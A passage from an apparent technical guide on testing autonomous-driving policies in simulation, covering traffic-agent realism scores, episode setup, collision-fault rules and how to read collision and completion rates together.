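If half of the recorded speeds fall in a bin that holds 20% of the simulated speeds, and the other half in a bin that holds 5%, m is 0.1. If the simulated car is always much faster than the real one, the bins that the recorded speeds fall in contain almost no simulated speeds, and m is close to zero. For collisions, the program checks only whether the car crashed at any point in a run. If the real car did not crash and the simulated one crashed in 4 of 32 runs, the likelihood is about 28/32, or 0.875.

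The program does the same for several other measures and takes a weighted average of the results. The kinematic measures are speed, acceleration and their equivalents for turning. The interaction measures are collisions, distance to the nearest object and time to collision, which is how long a vehicle would take to hit another if neither changed speed. The map measures are distance to the road edge and leaving the road. The 2025 version also counts running red lights, according to Waymo's *Sim Agents*. *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) gives the weights as 20% for kinematics, 45% for interaction and 35% for the map.

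A perfect copy of the recording scores less than 1 because a car's speed changes during the eight seconds and its values fall into more than one bin. Copies scored 0.722 under the 2023 rules and 0.80 in a later test under the 2024 rules, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable.

According to Waymo's *Challenges*, the company is holding no formal competition in 2026 but has kept the leaderboards open. The leading models have nearly equal scores. In the comparison by Pourkeshavarz and colleagues, their own model AutoWorld, which also learns from laser scans of the street, scores 0.7865. DecompGAIL scores 0.7864, SMART-R1 0.7858 and the original SMART 0.7814. The 0.0001 difference between AutoWorld and DecompGAIL is no reason for a tester to choose one over the other.

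The top models also tend to lack a setting for driving style. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) presents a model that has this setting and scores 0.7145, with most of its shortfall in collisions and off-road driving. For comparison, cars that continue at their last speed score 0.3985.

Distelzweig and colleagues applied the 2024 version of the score to the traffic agents in BehaviorBench. They used Interactive1k, a set of 1,000 recorded scenes chosen for dense traffic, merges, blocked lanes and similar situations. In each test, one model drove every vehicle.

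| Traffic | Realism score | Kinematics | Interaction | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| SMART | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| IDM | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Self-play with a simple reward | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Random movement | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

Random movement scores about 0.41 and recorded driving about 0.80. SMART covers 85% of the distance between them, IDM 67% and self-play 59%. IDM does surprisingly well for a formula that ignores a car merging from the next lane, partly because keeping to the lane and braking for the car ahead avoids most collisions and road departures, which count heavily in the score.

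Agents that drive very differently can also get the same overall score. The aggressive and cautious agents in BehaviorBench both score 0.68, although the aggressive agents end up an average of 5.4 metres from the recorded paths and the cautious ones 14.1 metres. The cautious agents score better on collisions but lose as much by driving too slowly. The speed measure, on which the aggressive agents score 0.131 and the cautious ones 0.020, is worth checking separately if the traffic needs to move at a normal pace.

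The score also depends on how the tester runs the model. Montali and colleagues found that the same prediction model scored 0.421 when its 32 futures varied and 0.338 when they were identical. SMART scored 0.74 with varied futures, so a tester who makes it repeatable by always taking the most probable token is using different traffic from what was scored.

In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse criticises the score for giving half its weight to collisions and off-road driving, both of which depend on recordings that contain errors. In 5,000 recorded scenes, 4.2% of the paths she checked included a collision and 16.3% left the road. She attributes nearly all the collisions to labelling errors, since the recordings are of ordinary driving. A policy that copied the human drivers exactly but never crashed or left the road scored 0.72, which would have put it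 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard.

She also objects that one brief contact counts as much as ten collisions in the same run. This matters less for background traffic, because a tester who counts episodes with a collision ignores repeated contacts too. Her objection about timing is more serious. The histogram pools all the steps of a run, so a car that brakes two seconds late can have the same spread of speeds as one that brakes on time. In a merge, braking two seconds late can make the car hit the ego.

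Cornelisse recommends treating safety as a separate requirement and judging everything else by comparison with human driving. This suits testers because crashes among the background traffic distort a test differently than unrealistic driving does.

### Close calls, variety and crashes

Peng and colleagues report such measures separately for nuPlan-R. They ran each kind of traffic for eight seconds around the same ego, a diffusion-based planner, in a set of difficult nuPlan scenes.

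They first compared how often vehicles come close to colliding. The program calculates times to collision in the simulation and in the recordings, makes a histogram of each, and measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D_KL(P ‖ M) + ½ D_KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q)/2

P and Q are the two histograms, and D_KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result is zero if the histograms are identical. If the time to collision is under three seconds in 10% of recorded moments but only 2% of simulated ones, the result is 0.015, using natural logarithms and two bins split at three seconds.

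Diversity is an entropy calculated from how similar the vehicles' paths are in endpoint, length and curvature. Higher values mean more varied paths. The last three columns give the percentage of vehicles that leave the road, the collision rate among social vehicles, and the collision rate between social vehicles and the ego vehicle.

| Traffic | Time-to-collision divergence | Diversity | Off road | Social–social collisions | Ego–social collisions |
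|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | – | 0.988 | 4.36% | 0.40% | 1.53% |
| IDM | 0.0615 | 0.841 | 0.00% | 0.17% | 2.33% |
| Diffusion without reactions | 0.0620 | 0.979 | 10.18% | 0.68% | 8.92% |
| Nexus | 0.0180 | 0.975 | 5.53% | 0.42% | 1.75% |
| nuPlan-R's agents | 0.0149 | 0.987 | 4.79% | 0.44% | 1.45% |

The log replay row is the most useful for judging the others. Over 4% of the recorded vehicles are counted as leaving the road, probably because of map or tracking errors and because people drive into car parks. A tester who required a rate of zero would reject the recordings and accept IDM, which gets zero by following the centre of the lane.

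IDM also has the fewest crashes among social vehicles, but it produces few close calls and little variety, and its vehicles hit the ego more often than those in log replay do. Variety alone is not enough either. The non-reactive diffusion model produces paths almost as varied as recorded ones, but its vehicles and the ego collide in 8.92% of cases.

The figures for nuPlan-R make its learned agents look somewhat better than they are, because they also count the replayed vehicles in each scene, which raise the match with the recordings. To judge the learned agents, a tester would have to calculate the figures for the reactive vehicles alone.

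The Waymo score can also depend on which road users it counts. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* that it covers only those selected by the benchmark, so they also measured collisions, road departures and traffic violations for every moving agent. A tester should do the same, because the ego vehicle may meet any of these agents.

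### Testing the traffic with someone else's ego

In the Sim Agents Challenge, the entrant simulates both the ego and the traffic. The rules require a separate model for each, and neither may have access to the other's next action, so that the traffic could in principle run with a new version of the ego. But the entrant still chooses both models. If the ego is a copy of the traffic agents, it merges when their model predicts it will and leaves enough room for their maneuvers.

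Montali and colleagues describe entries that make this problem worse by generating many possible futures and throwing away those with collisions. If the ego caused some of those collisions, the filtering makes the ego look safer than it is. Montali and colleagues suggest testing traffic with an ego policy that the entrant does not control.

Pourkeshavarz and colleagues ran this kind of test in nuPlan. A separate planner drove the ego vehicle, and either AutoWorld or Nexus drove all the other vehicles.

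| Ego planner | Traffic | Ego-to-agent collisions | Agent-to-agent collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | AutoWorld | 10.48% | 8.93% |
| Rule-based | Nexus | 34.51% | 22.02% |
| Learned | AutoWorld | 13.05% | 11.32% |
| Learned | Nexus | 38.29% | 27.24% |

The same rule-based planner has a collision rate of about 10% in one kind of traffic and 35% in the other. Reporting only the second figure would attribute to the planner a difference of 24 percentage points that comes from the traffic. AutoWorld also drove worse with the outside planner, with its off-road time rising to 12.69% from 5.93% when it controlled every vehicle.

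Bad traffic can also hide improvements in a policy. Suppose a policy causes a crash in 3% of episodes and, independently, the traffic causes one in 8%. The measured collision rate is 1 − 0.97 × 0.92, or 10.8%. If a better policy halves its own crashes to 1.5%, the measured rate falls only to 9.4%. Rules about fault can remove some of the traffic's crashes from the count, but they don't correct for crashes between other vehicles that affect the ego. Two social vehicles that collide in the ego's exit lane may leave it stuck until time runs out, or force it to swerve into a third vehicle.

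Nexus did far better in the nuPlan-R test than in the other paper's test, with an ego collision rate of 1.75% compared with 34.51%, and a rate among social vehicles of 0.42% compared with 22.02%. Neither paper states the denominator of its collision rates, so the gap doesn't establish that one group ran the model badly. One paper might count vehicles and the other scenes. The term "agent-to-agent" also needs a definition. Rahmani and colleagues, for example, define a scene collision rate that covers every pair of simulated agents except the ego.

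The choice of denominator probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Even if 0.42% is the share of vehicles that crash, only about 4% of 20-vehicle scenes would have a crash, far below 22%.

The tests differed in other ways. Peng and colleagues used a set of hard scenes and a different ego planner, and they updated ten times a second, while Pourkeshavarz and colleagues describe updates once a second. If Nexus updated that slowly in their test, its vehicles would often have responded to the ego too late.

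The published figures can therefore be compared within each study, but they don't provide a collision rate for Nexus that a tester can use elsewhere. The tester has to run the candidate traffic with the scenes and time step planned for the real test. The same run should include log replay, which shows how many collisions come from the recordings, the starting positions or the ego planner. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues include no log-replay baseline, so their table cannot show how much of AutoWorld's 10.48% the traffic caused.

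### Responding to something nobody recorded

Traffic with a high realism score may still respond badly when the ego behaves strangely. The score is higher when the traffic model makes the recorded future more likely, and that future includes only what the ego actually did on the day. If the policy under test stops halfway through a merge, no recording shows what the driver behind would have done. Log replay gets the best realism score in the BehaviorBench table, even though its traffic doesn't respond to the ego at all.

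The model may not need a recording of that exact event. Its training data contain many drivers braking for slow, stopped and merging cars, and it may have learned a general way of responding to them. Its 32 simulated futures also drift from the recording, so the vehicles have to handle some new positions to score well. This is a good reason to trust learned traffic when the ego merges late or hesitates at a turn, because human drivers do these things too.

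A traffic model's realism is a weaker reason to trust it when the ego does something that people rarely do. In BehaviorBench, SMART was the most realistic model compared. When it drove the ego, it caused a collision in 4.3% of drives among other SMART vehicles but in 35.7% among the cautious agents, which drove unlike people. A social vehicle faces the same difficulty when the ego drives strangely.

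Traffic models can also learn the wrong response to ordinary events from recordings. Wang, Xiang and colleagues point out that the recording car cannot see everything. A driver may brake for an obstacle hidden from it behind a lorry, so the data include the braking but not its cause. A model trained on such data can learn to stop for no reason, which can leave the ego stuck or make it brake hard.

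Staged manoeuvres can answer part of the objection, because physics limits how quickly a car can stop. Suppose the ego is standing still in its lane, 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s. A driver who takes a second to react has 25 metres left and needs to brake at 4.5 m/s², which is firm but possible. Traffic that regularly hits the ego here isn't fit for the test. If the gap were only 15 metres, the same driver would reach the ego before braking, so traffic that always stops in time makes the test too easy.

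Similar tests could use a sudden lane change or an ego vehicle that drives very slowly on a fast road. They would detect background vehicles that ignore the ego vehicle or have impossibly good reactions, but would not show whether real drivers would brake, swerve or change lanes.

### Fewer crashes, less human driving

Penalising collisions in training can make traffic agents crash less, but it may also make them drive less like people. Bitzer, Cimurs and colleagues tested this in *Analyzing Closed-loop Training Techniques for Realistic Traffic Agent Models*, using drone recordings of German motorway entries and exits. One of their best imitation methods had a collision rate of 0.39%. Adding a collision penalty cut this to 0.17%, but the off-road rate rose from 0.59% to 2.28%. The average distance from the recorded paths also grew from 0.93 to 1.47 metres, and speeds and accelerations matched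 human driving less well.

The cars had presumably learned to avoid each other by leaving the road. This makes the traffic worse for testing, because the collision rate fell by 0.22 percentage points while the off-road rate rose by 1.69 points.

Filtering a model's moves with hand-written safety rules can also make traffic less realistic. Wang, Xiang and colleagues used such rules to choose among possible moves from CAT-K, a refined version of SMART. Collisions fell from 4.7% to 4.2%, but the realism score also fell, from 0.7647 to 0.7611. Their own method, CRAFT, trains a second network to evaluate moves in the context of the whole scene. It reduced collisions by 31.2% without retraining the traffic model, and they report that realism remained competitive.

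The trade-off between realism and collisions is clearer with self-play. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues measured a realism score of 0.68 for plain self-play, which produced unrealistic speeds, accelerations and distances between vehicles. Adding a little human data raised the score to 0.725. SMART scored 0.755, the highest of the three, but it crashed more and completed fewer trips than self-play with human data.

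Whether reinforcement learning makes traffic less realistic depends on the reward. *RLFTSim* (2026) uses the Waymo realism score as the reward, and its model scores 0.7857, slightly above SMART's 0.7814. But training on the score also rewards its mistakes, including the recorded "collisions" that are really labelling errors.

Testers may also want to leave some dangerous driving in the traffic. Montali and colleagues warn that removing every collision excludes rare human behaviour, since distracted drivers exist and a poor planner ought to crash into them sometimes. Cornelisse's figures suggest that most collisions in the Waymo recordings are errors, so those recordings are a poor guide to how often real crashes should occur. Close calls are a better guide because they are far more common. A tester can remove agents that hit a stationary ego for no reason and still require the traffic to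 follow closely, brake late and leave small gaps about as often as people do.

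## Defining the episode and counting its outcomes

After setting up suitable traffic, a tester must decide where each drive starts, what counts as arriving, how much time the ego vehicle has and what ends the drive early. These choices don't change the policy, but they can substantially change its collision and completion rates. BehaviorBench is a useful example because most of its rules are published.

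### Where the drive starts

Every BehaviorBench episode starts from one of Waymo's recordings. One set of scenes, Random1k, is a random sample of 1,000. For the other, Interactive1k, Distelzweig and colleagues gave each candidate scene a score and kept the 1,000 highest:

S = λ · Σ wᵢ · min(cᵢ/τᵢ, 1)

Each cᵢ measures one kind of difficulty in the recorded drive, wᵢ is its weight, and τᵢ is the value above which cᵢ adds nothing more. The multiplier λ is 1 if the ego has to turn or change lanes to reach its goal, and 0.5 otherwise.

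| Difficulty | Weight | Maximum reached at |
|---|---|---|
| Road users whose recorded paths cross the ego's | 0.30 | 4 |
| Steps with a time to collision under 3 seconds | 0.20 | 60 |
| Changes in the ego's acceleration, weighted by closeness to others | 0.15 | 60 |
| Changes in the ego's steering, weighted the same way | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Road users within 40 metres at the start | 0.10 | 10 |
| Distance to the goal, in metres | 0.10 | 100 |

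A recorded lane change would score 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.075 + 0.075 + 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.58 if two paths cross the ego's, the time to collision is under three seconds for 30 steps, the acceleration and steering terms are at half their maximum, ten road users are nearby and the goal is 80 metres away. With the same numbers but no turn or lane change, the scene would score 0.29. A straight drive cannot score above 0.5, however busy the road, so the set is weighted towards turns and lane changes. Distelzweig and colleagues also excluded scenes with a goal less than 10 metres away or with fewer than three agents.

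The score depends only on the recording, so it doesn't favour any particular planner. Test14-Hard is a set of difficult nuPlan scenes, selected because one rule-based planner did worst in them. Distelzweig and colleagues object that this builds that planner's weaknesses into the test.

Interactive1k consists of hard scenes, so a collision rate measured on it will probably overstate how often the policy crashes in ordinary driving. Random1k is closer to ordinary driving, but it is still a sample of Waymo's published recordings, which are rich in interactions.

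The start state also includes the vehicles' motion just before the policy takes over, because many policies use the last second or so of movement to judge what others will do. *VectorWorld* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of an IDM ego on one-kilometre routes, in a simulator that generates new road and traffic as the ego drives. The ego collided in 45.5% of drives when vehicles started without a short motion history and 41.6% when they started with one. The history may not explain the whole difference, since 7.39% of vehicles overlapped another vehicle at the start without it, compared with 2.95% with it. A tester should remove scenes that begin with an overlap before running any policy, so that every policy faces the same set.

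### What counts as arriving

BehaviorBench counts a goal as reached when the ego is within 2 metres of it and below "a certain speed threshold". Lanes are often about 3.5 metres wide, so an ego in the middle of the next lane misses the goal. This is right for a double merge, where getting into the correct lane is the whole task, but harsh when two lanes lead to the same place and the goal is in the left one only because the human driver happened to be there.

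The missing speed threshold matters because the goal in such a scene is usually the human driver's position when the recording ended, and the driver was often still moving in the middle of a street. With a threshold of 5 m/s, an ego keeping up with traffic at 12 m/s would drive through its goal and fail, while a threshold of 30 m/s would hardly affect city driving. The training reward has no speed condition, so a policy could learn to reach the goal at a speed that fails the test.

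The time limit can matter even more. Waymo's recordings last about nine seconds. Suppose the human driver covered 90 metres in that time. A policy given the same nine seconds that averages 9 m/s instead of 10 ends up 9 metres short and times out, though a passenger would barely notice the difference in speed. With a limit of 12 seconds, it arrives with two seconds to spare. The shorter limit therefore tests whether the policy is as quick as the human driver, while the longer one tests only whether it gets through.

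nuPlan avoids some of this by measuring progress instead of arrival. As *Sequence of Expert* (2025) describes it, the ego passes or fails according to how much of the human driver's route it covers. The slower policy above would cover 90% and pass unless the required share were higher.

Published time limits don't always match the reported drives. Jiang and colleagues give each episode 400 steps of 0.1 seconds, or 40 seconds. A car would have to average 90 km/h to finish a one-kilometre route in that time, yet their IDM ego vehicle finished about half of its one-kilometre drives and apparently never timed out. These drives presumably had a longer limit.

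### What ends the drive and what disappears

A BehaviorBench episode ends when the ego reaches its goal, leaves the drivable area or collides with another agent. Simulators usually detect a collision by drawing a rectangle around each vehicle. In nuPlan, for example, a collision occurs when the ego's rectangle overlaps another agent's. Real cars have rounded corners, so two rectangles can overlap when the cars would have passed a few centimetres apart. This overlap check also doesn't distinguish a light scrape from a crash at 50 km/h, unless the tester records the speed at impact.

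If a drive ends at the first collision, the test can't record what would have happened next. Suppose a replayed car hits the ego from behind after three seconds, and the ego would have driven into a van after six. The test records only the first collision, which the ego didn't cause. In *AETHER*, a simulator that rebuilds recorded streets in 3D, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that log replay raises the collision rate but undercounts the collisions that the ego causes. Early endings like this are one possible reason.

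BehaviorBench removes social vehicles when they reach their own goals, leave the road or crash. Removing vehicles that have arrived stops them from blocking the road, and Distelzweig and colleagues also use it to make up for the lack of traffic lights and stop signs. But it can also help the ego. For example, if the van beside it in a double merge reaches its goal and disappears, a gap opens even though no driver made room. Crashed vehicles disappear too, so the ego never has to drive around a wreck.

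Letting vehicles drive on past their goals would be more realistic, but it requires a traffic agent that can continue without a destination. A simpler check is to mark every episode in which a vehicle was removed within, say, 30 metres in front of the ego. If the completion rate is much higher in those episodes than in the others, the removals may account for some of the policy's completions.

### Deciding who caused a collision

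Many benchmarks count only the collisions that their rules attribute to the ego. Distelzweig and colleagues follow nuPlan in using the positions and speeds of the two vehicles at the moment of contact:

| At the moment of contact | Is the ego at fault? |
|---|---|
| The ego is stationary | No |
| The other vehicle is stationary | Yes |
| The other vehicle is ahead and the ego is closing in | Yes |
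| The other vehicle is behind | Only if the ego is changing lanes |
| The contact is from the side | Only if the ego is changing lanes |
| The other party is a pedestrian or cyclist | Always |

A vehicle counts as stationary below 0.1 m/s, and the ego is closing in if the gap shrinks at more than 0.5 m/s. "Ahead" means within a 60° cone in front of the ego, "behind" means within a 30° sector at its rear, and every other angle counts as the side. The ego is changing lanes if it overlaps at least two lanes and has drifted more than 0.3 metres sideways relative to its heading. Requiring both conditions avoids blaming an ego that is only following a bend or driving down a narrow street.

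The rule for pedestrians and cyclists is strict, given that those in BehaviorBench can't react to the ego. If a replayed cyclist rides into the back of a stationary ego, the collision counts as the ego's fault.

Rules based on the moment of contact can also excuse a collision that the ego caused. Suppose the ego is driving at 10 m/s in a double merge and pulls in 5 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s. It straightens up, and one second later the car hits it from behind. By then the ego is in a single lane and no longer drifting, so it counts as not at fault. If the cars had touched a moment earlier, while the ego was still across two lanes, it would have counted as at fault. The ego can also count as at fault for a collision that another car caused. If another car cuts in sharply and the ego runs into it, the ego is at fault under these rules because it was closing in on a vehicle ahead.

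A tester can catch such cases by saving the last few seconds before each collision and having someone watch them. This is practical for a good policy, because even thousands of drives may produce only a few hundred collisions. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all 187 of their collisions.

Other researchers use simpler rules. Li and colleagues hold the ego responsible unless it is stationary or a faster vehicle hits it from behind. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) uses AlpaSim, a simulator from the chip company Nvidia, and counts any contact with the ego's front or side as its fault. The three definitions disagree about some common collisions:

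| Collision | Distelzweig and colleagues | Li and colleagues | *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faster car hits the ego from behind while the ego is changing lanes | At fault | Not at fault | Not at fault |
| A car drifts into the side of an ego that is keeping to its lane | Not at fault | At fault | At fault |
| A car scrapes the side of a stationary ego | Not at fault | Not at fault | At fault |

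At-fault rates from the three tests are therefore not comparable, even if everything else about the tests were the same.

Whether to count all collisions or only at-fault ones can also change which policy looks better. In their study of adding a little human data to self-play, Cornelisse and colleagues tested several policies among replayed human drivers, using fault rules borrowed from the NAVSIM benchmark. Plain self-play collided in 2.7% of scenes and was at fault in 2.1%. A version of SMART trained on the full set of Waymo recordings collided in 4.4% but was at fault in only 1.6%. Self-play therefore looks better on all collisions and SMART on at-fault ones, although the at-fault gap is no larger than the ±0.5-point spread reported for self-play. Nearly two-thirds of SMART's collisions were not its fault under these rules. A tester who discards those collisions can't tell whether the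 replayed cars hit SMART through no failing of its own or SMART drives in a way that gets it hit, for example by braking where a human driver would not.

### Giving every drive one outcome

The safest way to report the results is to put each drive into exactly one of five categories. Here are two invented policies after 1,000 episodes each:

| Outcome | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reached | 760 | 760 |
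| At-fault collision | 40 | 40 |
| Other collision | 20 | 150 |
| Left the road | 10 | 10 |
| Timeout | 170 | 40 |

If the tester publishes only the completion rate, the at-fault collision rate and the off-road rate, both policies get 76%, 4% and 1%. These figures don't show what happened in the other 19% of drives. In most of those, Policy A was waiting and Policy B was hit by another vehicle. Policy B's total collision rate is 19%, compared with 6% for Policy A.

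BehaviorBench's published results don't account for every drive. When Distelzweig and colleagues ran their plain self-play policy among replayed vehicles in Interactive1k, it reached its goal in 63.7% of drives, caused a collision in 21.2% and left the road in 0.8%. The other 14.3% could be timeouts, collisions caused by others or a mixture. Many may well be collisions, because replayed cars can't brake for the ego vehicle, but the published rates don't separate the two.

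Outcome rates can also add up to more than 100%. The goal, collision and off-road rates in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* add up to 100.55%, so some vehicles must have had more than one of these outcomes, such as hitting another car and then reaching the goal. A tester who lets drives continue after a collision should report how many reached the goal after one, because a completion rate that includes them counts trips with a crash as successes.

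Even when the first event ends the drive, two events can occur in the same tenth-of-a-second step. For example, an ego vehicle may swerve off the road and hit a parked car within one step. The tester needs a fixed rule for which event to record, and giving collisions priority prevents a crash from being counted only as "left the road".

### Collisions per drive, per kilometre or per trip

Dividing collisions by something other than the number of episodes can reverse a comparison. Suppose Policy C is more hesitant than Policy A and times out more often:

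| | Policy A | Policy C |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Collisions | 60 | 45 |
| Completed trips | 760 | 450 |
| Distance driven | 60 km | 36 km |
| Collisions per 100 episodes | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Collisions per kilometre | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Collisions per 100 completed trips | 7.9 | 10.0 |

Policy C has fewer collisions per episode but more per kilometre and per completed trip, because it covers less ground and finishes fewer trips. In the extreme case, a policy that never moves may have no collisions per episode, but its rates per kilometre and per completed trip are undefined because it has driven no distance and completed no trips.

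A rate per kilometre also helps compare drives of different lengths. Jiang and colleagues' IDM ego crashed in 7.5% of its 200-metre drives and 45.5% of its one-kilometre drives. It completed 91% of the short drives. If each 200-metre stretch of a long drive were as risky as a short drive, the ego would complete 0.91⁵ = 62% of the long drives and crash in about 31%. The extra length therefore accounts for most of the rise, and the rest may come from the scenes, since the simulator generated the long routes piece by piece and more of their vehicles overlapped at the start.

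Measuring collisions per kilometre gives an easy kilometre as much weight as a hard one. Adding a long, empty approach road to every double merge would lower the rate without making the merge safer. Collisions per attempt are easier to interpret for a test built around one manoeuvre.

Other failures need equally careful definitions. Jiang and colleagues define the off-road rate as a share of episodes in one place and as a share of time steps in another. Their collision, off-road and success rates add up to 100%, which suggests that the published figures are shares of episodes.

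### When several vehicles are under test

If each episode tests a single ego vehicle, the share of episodes with a collision equals the share of tested vehicles that collide. The two shares can differ when several automated vehicles are tested in the same scene.

*IntNet* (Parada, Yu and Angeloudis, 2026) trained automated vehicles to send each other their intended actions by radio. It counts an episode as an arrival only if every automated vehicle reaches its destination, and as a collision if at least one of them collides. If eight vehicles each had an independent 1% risk of colliding, the collision rate would be 1 − 0.99⁸ = 7.7%, nearly eight times the risk to a single vehicle.

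The vehicles' risks are not independent, because automated vehicles can hit each other. If every crash involved two of the eight, a 1% risk per vehicle would mean a crash in about 4% of episodes. Converting a team's crash rate into a rate per vehicle requires knowing how many of its vehicles were in each crash.

The arrival rate also drops quickly when an episode counts as a success only if every vehicle arrives. In a lane-merging test with three automated vehicles and no communication, all three arrived in only 10.3% of episodes. If the vehicles' chances were independent, each would still have arrived about 47% of the time, since 0.47³ is about 0.10. With IntNet, all three arrived in 93.2% of episodes, which under the same assumption is about 98% for each vehicle.

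The team rate also rises with the number of vehicles, even if each one drives just as well. Parada and colleagues tested an older communication method, IC3Net, at an intersection and found a collision rate of 2.2% with four vehicles and 15.4% with ten. If each vehicle's risk had stayed the same and been independent of the others', the rate with ten would have been about 5.4%. The other 10 points suggest that the vehicles avoided collisions less well when the intersection was crowded, although the reported spread with ten vehicles is ±7.4 points.

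Team rates are useful to someone who operates the whole group, since one crash can close an intersection to every vehicle. A passenger cares more about the rate for a single vehicle. Zhou and colleagues report something closer to this single-vehicle rate because they average their results over all the vehicles in training, so eight vehicles with a 1% risk each would give a reported rate of 1%.

Sometimes a definition of success doesn't make clear whether it applies to each automated vehicle or to all of them together. *Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines success as the share of episodes in which "the autonomous vehicle" finishes without a collision, but its scenes contain 5, 10 or 20 automated vehicles. One method it compares has a 94% success rate on a two-lane road. If there were ten automated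 vehicles with independent outcomes, a 94% rate for each vehicle would mean that all ten succeed in only 54% of episodes. If 94% were instead the rate for all ten together, each vehicle would succeed 99.4% of the time.

### What to publish with the rates

Anyone publishing a collision rate and a completion rate should also state:

- where the scenes came from, how the tester chose them and how many the tester removed
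- the goal radius, any speed condition and the time limit in seconds
- which events end a drive, and what happens to other vehicles that arrive or crash
- the number of drives with each of the five outcomes, and how the tester settled ties
- the fault rules, together with the count of all collisions
- the total distance driven
- how many vehicles were under test in each scene, and whether the rates describe one vehicle, an average or the whole group

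## Reading the two rates together

A car that never moves will rarely cause a crash. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows such a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. On one route, a learned planner called VAD proposed a path of zero length, and the car stayed at its starting point until time ran out. If nothing ran into it, a tester who counted only collisions would have given the drive a perfect score.

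A completion rate on its own has the opposite fault, because it can favor reckless driving. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) describes a car in CARLA that turned left into the path of an oncoming vehicle, hit it, returned to its lane and finished the route. If a collision doesn't end the episode, that drive counts as a completion. Even if it does, a reckless policy can still have the higher completion rate. A policy that always forces its way across a double merge, and crashes in 20% of drives, completes more trips than a careful one that waits for a gap and never gets one in 30% of them.

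### Seven methods on the same roads

Zhou and colleagues reported both rates for seven reinforcement learning methods, which differ mainly in how much information the vehicles share while they learn. With PPO (proximal policy optimisation), for example, each vehicle learns independently. Each cell below gives the collision rate, then the completion rate, in percent. The first three columns include only the vehicles in training. The last column adds background traffic that follows simple rules.

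| Method | Two-way road | Double merge | Intersection | Intersection with background traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0 / 97 | 77 / 23 | 83 / 20 | 92 / 5 |
| PPO | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 10 / 7 | 50 / 45 |
| MAAC | 0 / 100 | 42 / 58 | 0 / 100 | 32 / 68 |
| MFAC | 0 / 80 | 60 / 40 | 54 / 40 | 62 / 37 |
| Networked Fitted-Q | 0 / 30 | 70 / 25 | 40 / 23 | 75 / 20 |
| CommNet | 0 / 96 | 46 / 45 | 30 / 70 | 50 / 45 |
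| MADDPG | 0 / 100 | 10 / 90 | 0 / 100 | 30 / 70 |

The figures are averages over only ten episodes, and the paper gives two different results for CommNet in the double merge, 70 / 25 in its main table and 46 / 45 in the fuller table in the appendix. They are still useful for learning to read the two rates together.

On the two-way road, all seven methods have a collision rate of zero, but their completion rates range from 30% to 100%. At the intersection without background traffic, PPO has the third-lowest collision rate but the lowest completion rate. CommNet crashes three times as often as PPO there but finishes ten times as often.

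With background traffic, PPO's collision rate at the intersection rises from 10% to 50% and its completion rate from 7% to 45%. Judged by completion rate alone, the extra cars would seem to have helped. Zhou and colleagues don't explain the change. If they trained PPO separately for each setting, it may have learned to hold back without background traffic and to go when there was traffic.

In the last column, the methods rank in the same order on both rates, apart from a tie between PPO and CommNet. Each method's two rates there add up to between 95% and 100%, so nearly every drive ended in either a crash or an arrival, and the second rate adds little information. It adds the most when many drives end in neither outcome, as 83% of PPO's did at the quieter intersection, so it helps to calculate that remainder before comparing anything else.

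### Five policies among IDM vehicles

Distelzweig and colleagues tested five policies as the ego on Interactive1k, their set of 1,000 difficult scenes, with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controlling the other cars. The policies included IDM itself, SMART (the imitation model), and a plain self-play policy trained with PPO. They also included PDM, a rule-based planner that simulates 15 IDM drives at different target speeds over the next four seconds and carries out the best.

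The fifth policy, a hybrid, follows PDM until all 15 of PDM's options score zero, for example because each would crash or make no progress. It then simulates the self-play policy's eight highest-rated actions for one second each and picks the best.

| Policy | At-fault collisions | Goal reached | Left the road | All other drives | At-fault collisions per 100 completed trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
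| IDM | 1.7% | 15.4% | 1.1% | 81.8% | 11.0 |
| PDM | 1.7% | 24.8% | 0.7% | 72.8% | 6.9 |
| SMART | 14.3% | 34.0% | 5.0% | 46.7% | 42.1 |
| Self-play | 4.0% | 80.2% | 0.4% | 15.4% | 5.0 |
| Hybrid | 0.8% | 76.7% | 0.1% | 22.4% | 1.0 |

IDM's at-fault collision rate is less than half of self-play's, but it finishes fewer than one trip in six, while self-play finishes four in five. Over 80% of IDM's trips fall in the "other" column, which combines timeouts with collisions that weren't the ego's fault.

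Neither IDM nor PDM can change lanes, and Interactive1k favours scenes that require a turn or a lane change, so many of these trips were probably impossible for both. IDM's low completion rate is therefore not evidence of caution. On the benchmark's random sample of scenes, IDM completed 57.4% of its drives with almost the same at-fault rate, 1.6%.

The last column is the at-fault collision rate divided by the completion rate. At these rates, IDM would need about 650 attempts to complete 100 trips and would cause 11 collisions. Self-play would need 125 attempts and cause five, and the hybrid would need 130 and cause one.

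The ratio of collisions to completed trips is a useful check, but it can't replace the two rates. A policy that causes a collision in 1% of trips and completes 20% has 5 collisions per 100 completed trips, the same as one that causes a collision in 4% and completes 80%. A policy that completes one trip in a thousand and never crashes has a perfect ratio of zero. Using the ratio also assumes that a failed trip can succeed on another attempt, but a policy that can't change lanes will fail in the same scene every time.

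### When a safer-looking car just drove less

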